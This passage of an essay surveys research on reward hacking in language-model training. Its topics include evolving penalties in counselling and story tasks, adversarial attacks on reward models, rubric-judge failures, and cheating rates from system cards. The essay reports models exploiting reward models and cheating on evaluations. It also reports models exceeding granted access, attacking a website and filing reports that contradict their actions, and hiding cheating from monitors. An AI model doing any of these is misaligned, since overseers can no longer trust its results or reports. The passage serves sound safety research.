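Larger reward models did consistently better, so relabelling and scale can work together. The biggest improvement came when the policy optimized the average or the lowest score of the reward models from all rounds so far. With the 160-million-parameter models, these methods did nearly as well as pooling all the labels.

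### Retraining on known exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether more data could fix exploits they had already found. They trained a 35B language model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgements.

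The measure of quality was MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. The policy trained against the reward model alone peaked at a score of 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, although the proxy reward kept rising. By then, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

In a separate run, a language model had looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour and described 20, including asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words at length and offering a menu of options. More than 90% of replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone had at least one of these habits.

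Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model:

1. From responses written during training, they selected replies that had none of the 20 habits and that the original reward model scored above the 75th percentile.
2. They paired each one with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one of the habits, and marked the clean reply as preferred.
3. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model.
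4. They trained a policy against the new reward model.

Enlarging the dataset by half with data aimed at known failures did not prevent overoptimization. Accuracy on the reward model's test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. The new policy's MindEval score again rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing.

The researchers describe the exploits of the new reward model as mostly different from the old ones. Some are clearly new, such as signing off with a single word like "Night." or asking how an exercise felt before the patient had tried it. But several of the 15 entries for the new model closely match old ones, including stacked questions, long restatements, menus of options and lectures on why a technique works. The new exploits suggest that the policy found other gaps in the reward model. The extra pairs also seem not to have fully corrected some of the habits they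 were aimed at, since those habits recur.

The one-word replies might be a side effect of the repair. Many of the original 20 habits involved padding, so the new pairs probably taught the reward model to favour shorter replies. The comparison of the two lists is rough because even two runs against the same reward model might produce different lists.

The result suggests that one large batch of targeted data will not solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence against relabelling in general, because it covers only one round in one domain and uses an AI-rated benchmark as the ground truth. Two other AI judges confirmed the original decline, but about half of the drop from the peak came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rewards natural language without repeated phrases or templates.

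The extra pairs were also a poor substitute for new human labels. A language model's list determined which reply lost, and the old reward model's scores helped determine which one won. If the old reward model gave high scores to replies with a flaw that the list had missed, the preferred replies could contain that flaw and the new reward model would learn to reward it too. Psychologists comparing the optimized policy's replies might have caught it. The small change in test accuracy is weak evidence either way, because a test set of ordinary replies may contain few of the exploits.

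### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose correcting the reward during policy training without changing the reward model. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can add one penalty to a list. Each penalty describes a bad habit that the reward model appears to favour. A smaller model checks every response against the list, and each match lowers the response's reward by 0.5 points. The method removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

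They also tested the method on short stories, scored from 0 to 100 on a creative writing benchmark.

| Task | Reward | Best score | Average, steps 150–200 | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

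The penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline by about 60% in both tasks. Without them, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

Penalties also improved results with the retrained reward model and in a version of the counselling task where the policy wrote up to four replies in a row. In that version, the policy's repetition was visible to the reward model, but without penalties MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

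Timing may explain part of the advantage. The counselling run received 20 corrections at different points in training, while the retrained reward model stayed the same throughout. This resembles the many short rounds of the k-round formula. But the penalties also add a different kind of information, a language model's judgments of what makes a bad reply, so their success doesn't show that more preference labels would have worked as well. These judgments are another proxy that a policy could learn to exploit. The method also corrects habits only after they appear in the responses.

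### Searching for failures

Developers can also look for a reward model's weaknesses before optimizing a policy against it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to attack a reward model. This policy earned a high reward for responses that the target model scored above the starting policy's average but a second reward model scored very low. Strong disagreement between the two models suggests that a response is unlike the training data, and the second model's low score suggests that the response is bad.

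The attacks worked on some of the best reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed success in 100% of cases for a 27B reward model, 83% for a 70B model and 79% for a 340B model. Ordinary overoptimization produced such failures only 18% to 24% of the time. The 27B model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70B model could fail to penalize gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the 340B model rewarded text without punctuation.

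Label errors probably didn't cause these failures, because people easily recognize such answers as bad and most attacks on one reward model didn't work on another. The failures seem to come from gaps in what the training data covers, and even a reward model with 340 billion parameters still had them.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary responses and marked the ordinary ones as preferred. They then added the pairs to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the experiment with a gold model, however, the best gold reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that gold reward fell later and by less.

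Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. With two rounds of attacks, the procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. It also misses any bad response that both reward models score highly, because it relies on their disagreement.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, needed only one reward model. They took a policy that writes good responses and, at each step, chose the likely next word that most lowered the reward model's score. This produced good responses that the reward model underrated. A policy trained on reversed labels produced bad responses that the reward model overrated. Retraining on corrected examples made the reward models more robust on average to padding, capital letters, repetition and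 misspellings, without reducing accuracy on ordinary pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang don't present the method as a universal solution and suggest combining it with others.

### Coverage and pessimism

Mathematical analysis also suggests that coverage matters more than the number of labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed rewards that are a weighted sum of $f$ known features. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the fitted reward approaches the true one in the directions that the data cover, with an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{f/n}$. But in some cases, a policy that picks the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 on average, regardless of $n$.

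This can happen with response C from the earlier example, which labellers compared with A only once. C has a 12% chance of winning that comparison by luck and is 2 points worse than A, so a policy that follows the fitted scores loses at least 0.24 points on average. A million more comparisons between A and B wouldn't change this. Zhu and colleagues proved that a pessimistic method, which lowers the scores of responses with little support in the data, has a loss that shrinks like $\sqrt{f/n}$ if the data cover the good responses well enough.

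Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the loss depends on coverage. Choose a better policy as the target. For each response the target policy gives, calculate how many times likelier it is than under the starting policy, and let $C$ be the average. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. For any method of choosing responses, and any $C$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there are cases in which the method falls short of the target by at least

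$$\frac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The worst-case loss is at least 0.25 points at $C$ = 100 and 2.5 points at $C$ = 10,000. It can be this large because the average error can be small even when the error on a few responses is large. If the reward model is wrong by 10 points on one response in 10,000, that adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error.

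If the target policy is the starting policy restricted to a set of responses that it produces once in $C$ draws, the KL divergence between them is $\log C$. Each further nat multiplies this bound by about 1.65. Once developers label the optimized policy's responses, they can measure the reward model's error on them, so $C$ can be calculated relative to the optimized policy. It starts again at 1 and grows as the next round of optimization moves the policy away from that new starting point.

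Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-n can get worse once n is too large, and designed a pessimistic alternative that doesn't. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased under best-of-n, but didn't fall under the alternative. Pessimism can therefore prevent a decline without new labels, but the lower bound still limits how good the result can be.

### Whether repeated repairs converge

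Whether relabelling removes Goodhart effects depends on how quickly the remaining errors shrink. Suppose a reward model gives a false bonus to each of many features, and each round of relabelling removes the largest bonus. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the ideal policy favours a feature with a bonus of 1 by a factor of 22,000, but a feature with a bonus of 0.1 by a factor of only 2.7. Relabelling has mostly succeeded once no bonus is larger than the penalty weight.

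| Size of the bonuses | Rounds needed, penalty weight 0.1 | Rounds needed, penalty weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 4 | 7 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 9 | 99 |

In the first row, a few rounds are enough even under strong optimization. In the second row, optimizing ten times as hard requires about ten times as many rounds. The example also assumes that repairs never introduce new errors. The one-word counselling replies give some reason to doubt this assumption.

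The experiments so far are too short to show which row is closer to reality. Four simulated rounds narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward but didn't close it. Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds, but that shows only that one search method could no longer find failures. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model only once.

A better test would run for perhaps ten rounds. In each round, people would label the optimized policy's responses, and the test would push the new policy well past the previous peak. If the repairs converge, the peak should keep moving to higher KL, and the fall after it should shrink. New exploits should become rarer and less harmful, and old ones should not return. Attacks not used in training should also succeed less often.

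For comparison, a second set of reward models would need to be trained with the same number of new labels on the starting policy's responses. Otherwise it would be hard to separate the benefit of labelling the optimized policy's responses from the benefit of having more labels. The final judges would also need better information than the labellers had, such as an answer key or enough time to check sources. Without it, a policy that had only learned to produce responses the labellers liked would pass the test.

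## Whether better feedback counts as more data

A defender of the overfitting view can reply that label error shrinks too, because developers can improve the labels. They can give labellers more time and better tools, use AI judges that keep improving, or have a program check the answers. If feedback improves as fast as the policies do, no part of the gap between proxy and goal has to be permanent.

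This reply stretches the meaning of "more data". More labels of the same kind bring the reward model's score closer to $r_\infty$, the score that unlimited labels of that kind would produce. Better-informed labellers and new sources of judgement change $r_\infty$ itself.

One test of whether better feedback counts as more data is whether many more labels of the old kind would have had the same effect. Labelling the optimized policy's responses counts, at least in principle, because the same people would have given the same answers if the starting policy had produced those responses. Giving labellers better information doesn't count. If most labellers share a misconception, more of their labels would only repeat it, while a single labeller with a good reference book might get the answer right.

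"More data" can fairly include relabelling, but not a better judge. Someone could defend the broader claim that spending more on feedback removes Goodhart effects, but that claim is about how well people and machines can judge answers, and experiments on dataset size don't test it.

### Labellers with help

Giving people better information can matter more than giving them more pairs to check. In the Skywork experiment, the same people's checks were far more useful when they used search engines and AI assistants and followed a strict procedure.

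Other experiments measured the labellers directly. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a language model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 60%, which was low because the judges in that condition had neither the story nor a debate to go on.

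Help of this kind can also make extra labels useful again. If a debate raises labellers' accuracy on a hard question from 45% to 60%, adding labels makes the majority vote converge on the right answer instead of the wrong one, because the remaining label error is ordinary noise that averages out.

The assistant's help mostly corrects factual mistakes, though. A labeller who enjoys flattery may still enjoy it after reading an accurate critique, unless the critique or the instructions mention it. The assistant may also miss the same things as the policy, since both are usually language models with similar training.

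### AI labellers

AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a language model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that each response is better. Developers can use a larger model as the labeller, which might reduce label error directly.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of Reddit summaries. The smallest model agreed with the human labels 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. Some of that improvement may come from the larger models' weaker position bias, as AI labellers tend to favour a response because of its place in the pair, and small ones do so more. To reduce this bias, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

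The AI labellers' 78% does not establish human-level labelling, even though people labelling this dataset agree with each other an estimated 73% to 77% of the time. The human figure covers the whole dataset, while the AI labellers were given only pairs on which the human labeller had been confident.

Policies trained on AI labels and on human labels did about equally well at summarization. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting policy in 71% of comparisons, and the policy trained on human labels in 73%. The two policies tied when compared directly. On prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, evaluators judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels, which is weak evidence that AI labels can avoid some of the errors in human labels.

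None of this can show that human bias has gone, because human judgement is the standard throughout. Suppose labellers wrongly prefer a flattering answer on 15 of every 100 pairs and are right about the other 85. An AI labeller that copied them perfectly, bias included, would score 100% agreement. One that was always right would score 85%, the same as one that shared the whole bias and made unrelated mistakes on 15 other pairs. Removing the bias therefore lowers the agreement score, and the score alone can't be used to distinguish an unbiased labeller from a biased one that makes other mistakes.

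An AI labeller also has its own biases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that the reward inherits the judge's blind spots, which the policy can learn to exploit. Lee and colleagues warn that training could amplify these biases, and recommend trained human experts as the standard in fields like medicine and law.

In a variant of the method, the AI labeller scores each response from 1 to 10 during training, so developers don't need to train a reward model. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from the usual method 60% of the time, with a labeller of the same size. The variant removes the error from fitting a reward model to a limited set of labels, including the coverage gap between that model and its labeller, but the labeller's own errors remain in the reward.

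### Rewards that a program can check

Baldo and colleagues report that checkable rewards, such as unit tests for code, allow much longer optimization than preference models do. One reason is that they don't require fitting a reward model to labels. The checking program applies the same rule to unfamiliar responses as to familiar ones, so it has no finite-sample error and no coverage gap.

A test suite is still an incomplete description of what a developer wants, and some wrong programs pass. How much this matters depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 programs for each of two tasks, and 20 wrong programs pass the tests on each task.

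| Task | Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3,000 | 20 | 99% |
| Hard | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Hard, with tests that catch 9 in 10 of the wrong passes | 10 | 2 | 83% |

Extra tests help, so in this setting a kind of "more data" reduces an error in the specification itself. But someone has to know which tests to add, since running the old tests on more programs wouldn't catch anything new.

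The example also suggests why optimization can continue for so long. Every passing program gets the same reward, so there are no extreme scores to optimize for. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy shifts towards passing programs without changing the proportions among them. On the hard task, correctness rises from 0.1% towards 33% and then levels off. It never falls, but the outcome could still be worse if a wrong program that passes does more damage than one that visibly fails. Real training can depart from this pattern because the policy may find a flaw in the tests first and then get better at exploiting it.

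Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that a small fraction of the training mix consisted of computer-use tasks that required access the model hadn't been given. Training rewarded attempts to get around the restriction, and the habit spread to tasks that didn't reward it. More training on the same tasks would presumably have strengthened the habit.

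When Anthropic audited its computer-use tasks, it found that about half rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it. It has removed those tasks from future runs until it can improve them. The company had tested new tasks before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the exploits. It also hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its methods. A check that is adequate for one model can therefore fail for the next.

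*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that a program checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess backed by invented reasoning the same reward as a valid derivation.

### Written rubrics

Most questions have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, which list weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and last, its reward is 0.7.

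A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). In each field, only the judge differed between the two runs. They used three frontier models from different companies as a reference panel.

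The researchers measured the judge's failures by comparing versions of the policy 25 training steps apart. They calculated what share of the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous version were rejected by the whole panel. They measured the rubric's failures by asking judges to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on a seven-point scale, without showing them the rubric.

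| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training | 83% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejects | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the strong judge, the share of false credits was much lower and didn't grow during training. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits in total. The reward it assigned in training kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. 14B- and 32B-parameter policies trained with the weak judge on medical questions showed the same pattern, so enlarging the policy didn't help.

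Some of the strong judge's remaining false credits may be noise. If a judge wrongly credits 5% of 700 unmet criteria at random each time, about 33 will look newly credited at every comparison, even if the policy has learned nothing. The rising share under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation. Both judges also made similar errors, such as giving full credit for partly met criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that rubric checking has limits not specific to one model.

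The rubric's own failures are harder to fix. On the medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's answers had become more complete (+1.07 points), but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

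The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, which are much easier to list than every way an answer could mislead. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by mentioning a fact, adding a disclaimer or using some format, and only 9% to criteria about mistakes or unwanted content. An answer could fail every check in the second group and still score about 0.9. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

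These results are correlational, and each setting had only one training run. A verdict without a rubric is also a proxy, and the panel may dislike long answers more than patients do, but that can't easily explain the loss of factual correctness. Scores on HealthBench, a popular medical benchmark, kept rising under the strong judge, but HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and about three-quarters of its weight rewards answers for what they include.

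A stronger judge reduces something like the capacity error described earlier, while omissions in the rubric behave like label error. Repairing the omissions requires new judgement about what the rubric should say. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair them before training, and argues that most other methods act during training and leave the rubric's defects in place. The penalties that Baldo and colleagues added during training are in effect a growing list of things to avoid, which Mahmoud's rubrics lacked.

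A second judge catches only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects reward hacking from a widening gap between the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, reasoning that a fixed bias in either can't create or hide the gap. This is true if the bias adds the same amount to every response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead models a judge's score as true quality plus noise plus a bias that depends on features of the response, such as its length. If both judges overrate length equally, the policy can write longer and longer answers without changing the gap.

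Rules can also come from labels that developers already have. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, used a reasoning model to explain the preferred response in 256 labelled pairs and turned the explanations into a short list of rules. They then rewarded an 8B policy for following the rules as well as for its reward model score. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 21.6%, compared with 16.8% for the best policy trained without the rules, and it showed less reward hacking over longer training. This seems to support the overfitting view, since the labels held information that the reward model had missed. However, some of the gain may come from a preference that the researchers added themselves, when they told the judge to credit a rule only if the response was concise.

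### Rates in recent models

Developers have been changing all of these things at once, so one test is whether their newest models misbehave less. Most of the published figures concern cheating, where a model gets around a task's rules or checks instead of doing the task. Cheating has a similar cause to a fall in gold reward, which these figures don't measure.

Several rates have fallen from one model to the next. The first row comes from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, and the other figures come from the developers.

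| Measure | Earlier models | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking on impossible coding problems | 45% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Cheating that earned reward in coding tasks during training | 0.12–0.44% (Claude Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) | 0.06% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| Final report contradicts what the model did, on shared training tasks | 0.59% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
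| Going beyond the authorized target on a hard or impossible task | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The very low training rates include only successful cheating. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent Claude models, a classifier flagged cheating attempts in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes. On computer-use tasks outside its training, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time. Anthropic cautions that each model trained on a different mix of tasks, which may explain some of the differences between models.

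OpenAI built the test in the last row after its models attacked the website Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. A developer that has just studied a failure has probably also trained against it, which makes a perfect score less informative about other failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

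However, the evaluator METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The cheating made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

There are fewer comparable figures for sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

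Capability alone doesn't explain these changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the company's best score so far on an automated audit of model behaviour, although Claude Fable 5 was more capable overall. Mythos 5.1 then scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit. Sonnet 5 does fit the view that scale helps, since it was less aligned than Anthropic's more capable models.

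Comparisons across companies are just as mixed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites three reports. In two of them, more capable models generally did more reward hacking, though each report found an exception in a different company's models. In the third, more capable models did less. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests of computer hacking skills with strict rules about what a model may attack. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate had no clear relationship with capability. AISI concludes that training methods matter a great deal.

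A falling rate can also mean that cheating has become harder to see. AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. METR finds it mildly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

Some rates in the system cards fell between releases, but developers changed the model, the training tasks, the feedback and the monitoring together, so the cards don't show whether scale or better feedback was responsible. The four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues are much smaller, but they are better evidence about the cause because only the judge changed within each field.
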